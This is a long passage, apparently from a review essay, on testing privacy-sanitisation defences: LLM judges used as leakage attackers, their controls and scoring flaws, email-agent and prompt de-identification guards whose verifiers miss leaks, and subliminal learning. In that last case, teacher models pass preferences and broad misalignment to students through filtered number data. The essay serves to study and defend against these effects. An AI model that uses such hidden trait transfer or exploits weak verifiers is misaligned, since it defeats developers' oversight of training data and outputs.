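These rates make the leakage look worse than it is. Pang and colleagues counted a passage as reconstructed if the model recovered at least one missing identifier, and identifiers included ordinary numbers and song titles. The passages were also short extracts from Wikipedia articles about events, and the researchers assumed these articles were in the models' training data. In one example, the sanitizer had removed "Copenhagen" from a passage about the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest and changed "59th" to "31st". GPT-4 restored both, but the garbled text still contained "eurovision song" and "2014", so anyone could have looked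 up the host city.

The attack relied largely on information the model already had about the event, so it would probably recover much less from a private clinic note about an event that was never in the news.

The same researchers also tested a paraphrasing method that adds randomness as a language model chooses each word. The attack recovered fewer missing identifiers from its output, mainly because the method had removed fewer of them. The paraphrase of the Eurovision passage still named the city, the country, the winning singer and the song. The method's privacy budget grows with every word the model writes, so a long paraphrase can be formally differentially private and still contain nearly every fact in the original.

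## Testing the automated judges

Most leakage figures for rewritten text come from a language model that either guesses the hidden facts or judges whether a reader could. If the model is bad at this, a low figure may only mean that it missed the leaks. Two simple tests catch many such failures. The model should report a leak in the unedited Halvorsen note (a positive control) and none in a blank page (a negative control). The first test catches a model that labels every text clean, and the second catches one that flags everything.

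In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran controls of this kind on the patient descriptions in MedQA, court judgments from TAB and a set of synthetic social media posts. Other software had already removed names and similar identifiers. The researchers compared editors that try to remove the remaining clues to a person's sex, occupation or relationship status. Their main attacker was GPT-4o-mini, which answered multiple-choice questions about each person.

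When the researchers asked for a person's sex without supplying any text, the model tended to choose whichever option came first. They asked each question eight times with the options in varying orders. If the true answer happened to come first in seven of the eight, the model gave it an average probability of 0.87. A tester who skipped this no-text control could mistake such a high probability for a serious leak.

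In another test, the researchers removed the answer options and asked the attacker for a one-word answer or "unknown". They had decided beforehand to trust the results only if accuracy was at least 15 percentage points higher with the unedited text than with no text. MedQA met this threshold, with 20.7% against zero. The court judgments did not, with 10.5% against zero, so the researchers drew no conclusions from them. The attacker failed on about 94% of the edited MedQA texts, but that figure should be compared with the 79% it failed on before editing.

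### Misdirection scored as privacy

To allow for lucky guesses, Duong and colleagues score the leakage of each fact as

$$d = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{p-\pi}{1-\pi},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the attacker gives to the true answer after reading the text, and $\pi$ is the probability it gives without the text. The fraction measures how far the text moves the attacker from its initial guess towards certainty. Clipping turns any result below 0 into 0 and any result above 1 into 1.

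Suppose the attacker starts with a probability of 0.5 that Ruth Halvorsen is a woman. With invented values for $p$, three versions of a sentence in her note would score as follows:

| Sentence | $p$ | Before clipping | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asks about returning to work. | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| They ask about returning to work. | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| He asks about returning to work. | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0 |

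The third version gets a perfect privacy score because the attacker confidently guesses the wrong sex. But if the editor always swaps "she" and "he", anyone who knows this can work out the true sex by reversing the swap.

Duong and colleagues built such an editor, called SWAP, to test the score. Wherever a comparison editor redacts a word, SWAP writes the opposite-sex word instead, so the two outputs differ only in those words. On MedQA, SWAP had the lowest leakage score of the eight text versions they compared. For sex alone, SWAP scored 0.241 and the redacted text scored 0.495.

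SWAP can score better than redaction because a redacted note often contains other clues, such as a pregnancy, that keep $p$ above the initial guess. In a swapped note, a false pronoun may outweigh those clues. When the researchers told the attacker about the swap, its average probability for the true sex rose from 0.252 to 0.769, and SWAP's leakage score rose to 0.654. Since the text had not changed, it must already have contained the information.

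Removing the clipping would not help, because SWAP's negative scores would then also count in its favor. Plain accuracy has the same flaw. It makes SWAP look far safer than redaction, because the attacker named the right sex 25.8% of the time on SWAP's text and 67.6% of the time on the redacted text. But reversing every answer on SWAP's text would give the right sex 74.2% of the time.

AUC can reveal this. Here it is the probability that the attacker rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman. A value of 0.5 means the attacker can't tell men from women. Values near 0 or 1 mean it can, although near 0 its answers are backwards. SWAP's AUC was 0.18, and it fell from first place to sixth when ranked by distance from 0.5.

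This shows convincingly that a failed guess is not the same as privacy, but SWAP is an extreme case. The recovery test needed an attacker who knew the rule. On the court judgments, the clipped score did not favour SWAP over redaction, although the researchers had predicted it would. Knowing the rule would not help an attacker undo a false value chosen at random, so more of the privacy measured for a method like IncogniText, which gives the attacker a false target, may be real.

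Ordinary editors also mislead the attacker, though less often. On MedQA, the attacker leaned towards the wrong sex for about a quarter of people after most of these editors were applied, compared with 14% before editing. SACC, the researchers' own editor, mostly swaps sex words for neutral ones, and about a third of its measured drop in leaks came from such wrong guesses. When the researchers explained each ordinary editor's rules to the attacker, it became less confident of the true sex, so these wrong guesses don't mean that an attacker could recover the truth.

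### Changing the attacker, and asking about the wrong person

A second attacker might rank the same editors differently. Duong and colleagues repeated their comparisons with three families of models and found that the choice of family changed 124 of 504 verdicts. Only five of those changes reversed which text looked more private. The other 119 changed only whether the difference was statistically clear.

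It is easier to rank sanitization methods correctly than to measure how much each one leaks. In RedacBench, changing the judge moved the scores but not the order of the methods. Rankings can still depend on the attacker, however. On the court judgments, SACC's neutral wording leaked less than redaction against two of the three attackers and more against the third. All three differences were small but statistically clear.

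A more basic error was that the attacker described the wrong person. In unedited court judgments, it identified the sex of the first person named almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98. For everyone else, the AUC was 0.32, because the attacker tended to give them the first person's sex. The combined AUC was 0.53, which wrongly suggests that the judgments reveal almost nothing about sex. In the Halvorsen note, an attacker making the same mistake would answer a question about Carl from the details about Ruth. A tester would then record Carl's sex as hidden, although the note calls him a husband.

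Part of the confusion came from the questions. In 73 of the 244 questions about a person's sex, the phrase meant to identify the person, often just "the applicant", also fitted someone else in the same court judgment.

Refusals also make leakage scores harder to interpret. GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to reason before answering, refused to answer for about 22% of SACC's MedQA texts but only 2% of the unedited ones. SACC lowered the leakage score by 0.095 when the researchers excluded refusals, and by 0.250 when they counted each refusal as no leakage. A refusal may mean that the text contains no clue, or only that the model won't guess, as when Wen and Li told Gemini to protect privacy.

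Duong and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. GPT-4o-mini, their main attacker, had written the answer key for MedQA, and the other two main attackers were smaller than some that earlier researchers had used. All the texts were in English. With only 144 court judgments, the study could not detect differences in leakage smaller than about 0.04 to 0.09. The score also leaves out facts that the attacker already guesses well without the text, so it doesn't measure the risk to a whole population.

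### Judges of what the text has lost

Language models also judge how much useful content a sanitized text keeps. The natural control is to give the judge an unedited text, in which it should find nearly all the content and few new faults. Duong and colleagues ran this test on three models, and two failed it.

The researchers had chosen GPT-4.1, the strongest of the three models, as their main judge in advance, but it found only 66.5% of the listed facts in the unedited passages, short of the 70% they had required. GPT-4o-mini found faults of grammar or fluency in 24.1% of the unedited passages and 25.7% of SACC's rewritten ones, so the researchers could learn little about the editing from its complaints. Only Qwen3-30B-A3B passed. The researchers drew no conclusions from any of the judges and instead recruited three volunteers to rate 60 passages. The automated judges rated content and fluency,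 so their failure isn't direct evidence that models misjudge leakage. But nobody would have noticed the problem without the unedited passages as a control.

In *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025), clinicians found a worse problem in JSC, a measure other researchers had published that is meant to detect lost clinical information. A program predicts diagnosis codes from a note before and after sanitization. JSC is the number of codes predicted from both versions divided by the number predicted from either.

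This would probably catch the removal of "Wilson" from "Wilson's disease", since the code for the disease would disappear. It could easily miss the removal of "trientine", a drug a doctor would want to know about, because the diagnosis would stay the same. It can miss changes to test results, family circumstances or employment for the same reason.

To check JSC, the team compared the notes sentence by sentence and marked which changes mattered clinically. They then measured the correlation between JSC and the share of sentences that had kept their meaning, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is no relationship. They also tested their own measure, CIRE, in which a Llama model compares short passages directly.

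| Text | JSC | CIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Referral letters to rheumatologists | −0.34 | 0.78 |
| Hospital discharge summaries | 0.04 | 0.40 |

JSC did not work here. On the referral letters, notes with better scores tended to have lost more. CIRE did much better, which is evidence that a language model can detect changes in meaning that a narrower program misses. But the test used only ten notes of each type, sanitized by three tools, so a correlation of 0.73 for one tool on one type of note could plausibly reflect a true value anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. Aghakasiri and colleagues also say that CIRE's precision and recall need substantial improvement.

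Precision scores count a deleted "the" and a deleted drug name as equal errors, so they don't show how much clinically important text a tool removes. For each of three tools on each type of text, the human reviewers examined 500 pieces of harmless text that the tool had wrongly removed. The share that mattered clinically ranged from 3% to 89%. For Llama 3.3, it was 18% in the referral letters and 50% in the discharge summaries, and physicians rated about three-quarters of those losses as serious.

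### Do models and people agree about privacy?

Researchers often defend an LLM judge by showing that its ratings match human ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes, 2025) asked 677 people and 13 models to rate how private 250 texts were, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The texts included medical questions, company e-mails, online confessions and restaurant reviews. Each person rated 20 texts.

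The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

| Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All the people | 0.39 |
| Average pair of people | 0.54 |
| All 13 models | 0.58 |
| Seven proprietary models | 0.84 |
| Three OpenAI models | 0.98 |
| The two smallest models | 0.13 |

The larger models agreed closely with the average human rating of each text, but much less with individual raters. Some of that difference is expected, because each average combined about 55 ratings, which smooths out personal views that no judge could predict.

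Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that models may be more objective than people here, partly because many pairs of models agreed more than the average pair of people. But each participant rated only 20 of the 250 texts, so two participants would have rated only one or two of the same texts on average, far too few to measure how well they agree. High agreement between models also doesn't prove that they are accurate, since models from one company may make the same mistakes.

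These raters also had no right answer to find. Some participants went by how sensitive the topic was, while one called every text harmless if it didn't identify anyone. A judge that matches the average of such views is useful to a company that wants to know what its customers would consider private, but it is a poor guide to leakage because most people don't know that trientine implies Wilson's disease. They might rate the paraphrased Halvorsen note as only mildly private, and a judge that matched their ratings perfectly would make the same mistake.

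People disagree about the privacy of AI replies too. *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with 94 participants and 90 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a benchmark that tests whether models reveal private information in everyday tasks. Participants who rated the same replies agreed little with one another. A single "human" score for such a reply may therefore hide substantial disagreement.

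Automated judges of de-identified clinical notes can be checked against an answer key, at least for listed identifiers. In *Towards Automatic Evaluation and Selection of PHI De-identification Models via Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had eight systems find identifiers in 100 hospital notes. Six language models then counted how many of the findings were correct, without seeing the answer key. The estimated recall of one system, GPT-3.5, ranged from 0.27 to 0.87 depending on the judge. That range is too wide for a hospital to use any of the estimates to decide whether the system was safe.

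Wu and colleagues aimed only to pick the best system. They used a language model to combine the judges' results and report that the rankings closely matched those based on expert annotations and human review. But the top-ranked system may be the wrong choice for a hospital worried mainly about leaks. Llama-70B won overall and tended to flag harmless text less often, while four of the six judges estimated that GPT-3.5 had the highest recall.

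### What would justify relying on a judge

The case for LLM judges is still strong, partly because they are cheap. Meisenbacher and colleagues paid £2,031 for 13,540 human ratings and less than $20 for 16,250 model ratings. At that price, a hospital could afford to check every outgoing note instead of a sample. Models also respond to meaning, so they can catch a diagnosis implied by a drug, which a pattern scanner would miss. Xin and colleagues found that models can be reliable on narrow questions with a clear answer, such as whether a record supports a given claim.

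But whoever relies on a judge should first test it on the job it will do. Duong and colleagues propose a checklist for reporting leakage scores:

- **The score.** Report a measure that also counts misleading the attacker, and AUC where it applies. If the editing rule is public, test an attacker who knows it.
- **The person.** Describe each person in the same way for every editor, and report results for the first-named person separately from the rest.
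- **The attacker.** Report every attacker, including any that reverses a result, and show the results with refusals counted both ways.
- **The uncertainty.** Distinguish a reversed ranking from a difference that merely became unclear, give the smallest difference the test could have detected, and validate any measure of lost content.

These would make published comparisons much easier to interpret. A hospital that wants to approve individual notes also needs to know what share of real leaks its judge catches. Unedited notes alone are too easy a test, since almost any model can find a full name and a record number. The hospital needs to plant realistic leaks too, including less obvious ones such as a drug that reveals a disease.

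If the judge catches every planted leak, the hospital needs about 30 of them to be 95% confident that the judge catches at least 90% of such leaks, and about 300 to be equally confident that it catches at least 99% (the rule of three). The hospital should test each type of leak that matters separately, since a judge that finds every leftover phone number may still miss what a mention of trientine reveals about a patient.

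A blank page is also too easy a test, because a judge could leave it unflagged and still flag every real note. Staff would then have to review everything by hand. Synthetic notes about invented patients are a better test for false alarms, provided someone has checked that the generator didn't copy a real case.

To test a judge on inference, the hospital should score it against the true hidden facts, not people's opinions of the text. The judge should be a different model from the one that rewrote the text, and the hospital should repeat the tests whenever the prompt, the model or the type of note changes. Passing shows only that the judge finds the kinds of leak in the test. It can't rule out linkage through a newspaper story that wasn't in its data.

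## How rewriting defences for AI outputs are tested

What a check needs to find depends on what the rewriting defence is meant to hide. Most defences try to hide one of four things:

- personal data in an assistant's or agent's reply
- private details in a prompt sent to a remote model
- content that a policy bars
- the traits of a model that writes training data for another model

A model's traits are the hardest thing to check for by reading the text, because testers can't list in advance what should be missing, as they usually can with personal data.

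### An agent that writes e-mails

An AI agent with access to someone's mailbox can easily reveal too much in a reply. *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (Cai, Huang and Hou, 2026) tested a defence against this on 149 e-mail tasks with 480 private details, such as salaries and medical conditions. After the agent drafts an e-mail, a small local model rewrites it under a "contract" that lists what to keep, what to make vaguer and what not to add. A checker then approves the e-mail or sends it back, and the software blocks the e-mail if no version passes.

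Each task came in two versions, an ordinary request and one that pressed the agent for exact values, raw records or sources. A language model given the list of private details then judged whether the final e-mail revealed any of them, directly or by strong implication.

| Defence | Leaking e-mails, ordinary requests | Leaking e-mails, pressing requests |
|---|---|---|
| Checker, with the agent making repairs | 17 (11.4%) | 42 (28.2%) |
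| Rewriter alone | 8 (5.4%) | 32 (21.5%) |
| Rewriter and checker | 6 (4.0%) | 28 (18.8%) |

The rewriter seems to have helped, but it is less clear that the checker added much. On the pressing requests, the checker sent rewritten drafts back only about six times, and it approved 28 e-mails in which the judge then found leaks. The checker and the judge were the same model with different instructions, so the judge probably found more because it had the list of private details, which no checker has in real use.

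The four-e-mail difference between the last two rows could also be due to chance. When Cai and colleagues reran the rewriter on the same drafts with a simpler prompt, 22 e-mails leaked instead of 32, a bigger change than the one from adding the checker.

All these counts may be too low, because a model that misses an implication as the checker may miss it again as the judge. The researchers spot-checked the verdicts by hand but did not run a formal human review.

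One e-mail concerned a student's health. The rewriter working alone removed the most explicit wording but left references to respiratory care, environmental triggers and clearance for activities. The judge decided that a reader could still work out two of the three private facts. The full system's version revealed none of them.

### Prompts checked before they leave the computer

DR-SL, the system described in *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference*, rewrites a prompt on the user's own computer to hide private details from the cloud model's provider. DR-SL attacks the rewritten prompt before releasing it, by having a local model answer at least 75 questions about the hidden values. The prompt passes if the 95% upper limit on the share of correct answers is no more than 5% and the prompt still contains enough information for the task.

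The developers tested DR-SL on 160 invented prompts about medicine, banking, travel and law, and 70 passed. Two stronger outside models then attacked the prompts. They recovered 49% and 43% of the hidden values from the 70 that passed and about 40% from the 90 that failed, so the passing prompts were, if anything, less well protected. The passing prompts had gone through fewer rounds of rewriting.

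The cause was that the rewriting step had missed repeated mentions, so 159 of the 160 prompts still contained at least one sensitive value word for word. The local model replied that it didn't know the answers, even though they were in the text it was given. When the developers asked it to list every personal value in 30 of the passing prompts, it found 99% of the leftover values.

The confidence limit did not protect against this. Zero correct answers out of 75 gives an upper limit of 4.9%, but, as with clustered misses, the 75 questions were not independent. They covered the same few values and went to the same model, so they mostly measured how that model responds to that kind of question.

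When the listing question replaced the original ones, 8 prompts passed instead of 70. Six of the 8 were legal prompts, and the outside models still recovered 32% of the values from them, including the name of a law firm.

The developers' last safeguard is a plain text search that deletes any listed values that remain. After this search, neither outside model recovered any values from the 160 prompts. That was almost guaranteed, because the models got credit only for exact values on the list, which the search had deleted. The paper acknowledges that a reader might still infer something from the remaining text. It also pools about 12,000 questions to put the upper bound on leakage below 0.1%, but applying the rule of three to the 160 prompts gives an upper bound of 1.9%.

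The search also made the prompts useless for the test questions, which asked for exact values. A version that replaced values with ranges or categories was more useful, scoring 0.43 compared with 1 for the original prompts. On 120 other prompts in which fewer of the private details mattered to the task, DR-SL could release 67.5% without human review.

This is still one of the most informative tests of a rewriting defence, because the developers attacked their own approved output and published the result. If they had relied on the local verdict alone, they would have reported leakage below 5% for prompts that still contained nearly half of their secrets.

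### Replies that must follow a policy

*PerceptFence* (2026) describes a guard for an AI assistant that can see a user's shared screen. The guard can block, redact or paraphrase a reply. It checks the reply against a list of forbidden strings and fixed patterns for indirect references, such as a reply that reveals that a hidden item exists. It never receives the text on the screen, so hostile text there can't influence it.

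But this also means that the guard recognises only what someone configured in advance for the test session. A good result would therefore be weak evidence of its recall on new material. When the developers tested the guard alone on sensitive cases, it blocked every reply. It would have scored perfectly on a simple count of leaks, but it achieved none of the outcomes they wanted.

Other systems correct a reply instead of blocking it. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university assistant whose guardrail corrects minor policy violations in a draft and rejects drafts with major ones. Testers need to measure both how many violations such a system notices and how often its corrected replies still contain one. RedacBench is better suited to measuring what remains after correction, because it scores what a reader can still infer from redacted text.

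### Owls in the numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that has nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. In all the previous cases, the text contains something that a good enough reader could find, but here it apparently doesn't.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure, which works like this for a preference for owls:

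1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. A "student", which is a fresh copy of the same model, trains on the remaining numbers. It never sees the instruction about owls.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

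Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that students trained this way chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that the filter removed between 23% and 38% of the number data, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples.

Teacher models also passed on preferences through computer code and written-out mathematical reasoning. Teachers trained to be broadly misaligned passed on that misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

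The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's models, but in Qwen2.5-7B, a model with public weights, Cloud and colleagues found it for only a few animals. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues later studied several small models with public weights and could not reliably pass on misalignment. The evidence is therefore much stronger for harmless preferences than for dangerous traits.

### Why a shared starting point matters

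Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the theorem as saying that one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the data is about.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and that the teacher acquires its trait through a small change $\Delta$ to them. On any given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between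 this change and the teacher's is

$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, even when the input is a list of numbers. The argument fails for a student with different starting weights, because its $J$ would be different and the difference between the outputs would no longer be $J\Delta$.

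The theorem covers a single small training step, while real training takes many steps on sampled text. It explains why a trait can pass to the student but not how strongly the trait will transfer.

Shared weights act here much like auxiliary information in a linkage attack. The numbers affect a student that has those weights, but a judge reading only the numbers sees correct answers to an arithmetic exercise.

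Using a student with a different starting point is therefore a sensible but incomplete defence. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can also pass between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of topics. Draganov and colleagues demonstrated this with ordinary written answers, after filtering out every explicit mention of the trait. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) reports that none of the defences tested on that data reliably detected or removed the bias, even when the defender knew what it was.

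Jürß and Liò had more success by looking at whole datasets. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the average for clean models' answers to the same question, and averaged the differences over the dataset. They then found the 20 words or phrases closest to the result. When they had a clean copy of the teacher for comparison, at least one of the 20 was related to the true bias 97% of the time, and 7% of comparisons gave false alarms. Without that copy, the figures were 57% and 11%.

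This is useful evidence that some hidden biases leave traces in text. But every dataset in the test came entirely from a biased teacher and had only one bias, so finding a bias in a mostly clean dataset would be harder. The method also identifies the topic of a bias without showing whether the teacher was biased for or against it. And it works only on natural language, so it can't check lists of numbers.

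### Whether paraphrasing stops the transfer

If a model's phrasing carries a trait, rewording the text might remove it. Gisler and colleagues tested the related question of whether a biased model passes on its bias when it paraphrases someone else's sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, several times each.

The researchers had a language model score how faithful each paraphrase was and discarded any that scored 0.95 or less. They also removed paraphrases containing words linked to the animal. For the animals with the strongest effects, a second model rechecked a sample of the accepted paraphrases and rejected about 2%, and the researchers found no systematic change of meaning when they inspected examples themselves.

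Students trained on these paraphrases still picked up the preference. They chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often, and eagles 11.1 points more often, than students trained on paraphrases from a model with no stated preference. The effect was under 3 points for elephants and wolves and not statistically significant for owls.

The researchers then had the dolphin-loving model paraphrase insults about dolphins, such as a sentence calling them vicious bullies. Students trained on these paraphrases still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often. Students trained on a neutral model's paraphrases of the same insults showed no significant increase, so training on text about dolphins doesn't by itself explain the result. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a preference for tigers similarly transferred through paraphrases in a different model, Llama 3.1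 8B.

These experiments show that a developer shouldn't ask a suspect model to clean up training data, because the rewriter can be the source of the trait. They don't show what happens when an unbiased model rewrites a biased model's answers, which is how a rewriting defence would normally work.

In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa and colleagues (2026) tested paraphrasing as a defence and found that students still acquired the trait in many settings. But they reworded only the questions and left the teacher's answers unchanged, so this is weak evidence against rewriting the answers. The failure of the defences tested on Draganov and colleagues' data is a better reason for pessimism. Paraphrasing hardly applies to number sequences, since a list of numbers can't be paraphrased without changing it.

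Changing how the student trains has worked better. Yanagisawa and colleagues penalised students for diverging from the original model, with the strongest penalty at the start of training. With number sequences, this cut the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal from 3.0 to 0.2 percentage points.

Another approach targets "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different words or numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work in which ignoring those positions during training removed most of the transfer. However, Egan and colleagues point out that the defender must already know the trait.

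### A trait that comes and goes

Nief and colleagues think the effect is too fragile to pass on traits reliably. In their experiments it appeared only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and it disappeared when training adjusted all of a model's weights. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can say whether this explains the original results.

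The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training, but in 12.9% when the prompt was empty. The original model mentioned them in 8.9%.

A result like that might reassure a developer who tests the student only with the empty prompt. Vo and colleagues found a reason for caution. They passed a love of owls through ten generations of models, each trained on numbers from the one before. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer, their students in 55.6%, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. (The researchers chose two of the three chains because more of their teachers' data survived the filter, so these rates may not be typical.)

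With the system prompt removed, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but a measurement of the models' internal activity still detected the trait on every question. When the researchers added the same pattern of activity to the original model, it began to mention owls, even without the system prompt. A behavioural test can therefore miss a trait that the student still carries, just as an attack can fail on a text that leaks.

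### Measured against clinical practice

Five lessons from clinical text apply to these tests: measuring recall on unseen material, counting leaks per document, using an independent checker, testing against an attacker who knows the rewriting rule, and running controls on the judge. The table compares the three best-documented studies.

| Lesson | Cai and colleagues | DR-SL | Gisler and colleagues |
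|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen material | Partly: another team's tasks, all e-mails | Partly: separate test prompts, but all synthetic | Partly: five animals, one model |
| Leaks per document | Yes | Partly: mainly the average share of values recovered | Does not apply |
| Independent checker | No: the judge and checker are the same model | Yes: two outside models | Yes: the student's behaviour |
| Attacker who knows the rule | No | No | Does not apply |
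| Controls for the judge | Spot checks only | Yes: attacks on unedited prompts | Yes: a neutral teacher and an untrained student |

Using an independent checker made the biggest difference. The local verifier in DR-SL and the outside models gave opposite verdicts on the same 70 prompts. Cai and colleagues' judge has not been compared with an independent model in this way. Running another company's model on the 298 final e-mails from their full system would take little work and could change the results considerably.

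The DR-SL tests also included attacks on the unedited prompts, from which the outside models recovered 77% and 79% of the values. This baseline makes the later figures easier to interpret because it shows that these attackers could find secrets. Even before the final text search, rewriting reduced recovery to between 41% and 44% across all 160 prompts.

These averages hide how many prompts leaked. Before the final text search, 159 of the 160 still contained at least one value.

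Neither privacy defence faced an attacker who knew how it rewrites text. An attacker who knows that an e-mail agent turns exact salaries into ranges could ask for the same salary in several ways and see where the ranges overlap. The pressing requests in Cai and colleagues' test asked for details more forcefully but didn't exploit the contract. Clinical researchers have rarely tested defences against this kind of attacker either, although the parrot attack, which learned from the hospital's own surrogates, came close.

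None of the three studies measured recall on real material from a new source, as a hospital would want. Scores can fall a long way on unfamiliar text, as they did on the 2016 psychiatric records and the Belgian primary-care notes. A developer whose rewriter has been exposed only to e-mails should expect a similar drop on calendar entries or chat messages. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that these would need their own rules.

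### When there is nothing to mark

Clinical benchmarks can measure recall because annotators mostly agree on what to mark.

An annotator could not mark where a list of numbers carries a love of owls. Divergence tokens come closest to a marked span, but finding them requires comparing teachers with different traits, so the tester must already suspect the trait. Counting leaking documents also makes little sense, because one sequence of numbers may contribute almost nothing while 10,000 together change the student's behaviour.

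Dangerous knowledge can cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a policy bars instructions for making a poison, and a rewriter removes every chemical name from a reply. A harmless-looking remark about temperature may still give an expert the one step they were missing. Whether that remark is a leak depends on what the reader already knows, so two careful annotators could mark different sentences as leaks. A better test compares how well people or models solve a similar but harmless problem with and without the rewritten text. Tests of attribute inference use the same comparison to account for lucky guesses.

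Testers can plant traits in the same way that they plant leaks. They give several teacher models known traits, run the teachers' data through the whole defence, train student models on the output and compare them with students of a neutral teacher. This measures how often the defence stops the planted traits, but it requires training many models. The results are much weaker evidence about traits that nobody thought to plant.

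Egan and colleagues try to find unknown traits by examining the students' weights. They train several students on different kinds of data from the same teacher and look for a change that all the students share. A trait of the teacher should show up in much the same way in every student, even though what they learn about their own tasks varies. When the researchers strengthen the shared change, the model begins to mention the trait in answers to unrelated questions. In their experiments, this revealed the teachers' favourite animals without the researchers telling the software what to look for.

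The method assumes that the trait transfers consistently and isn't needed for the tasks. It always returns some shared change, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person has to decide what that change means.
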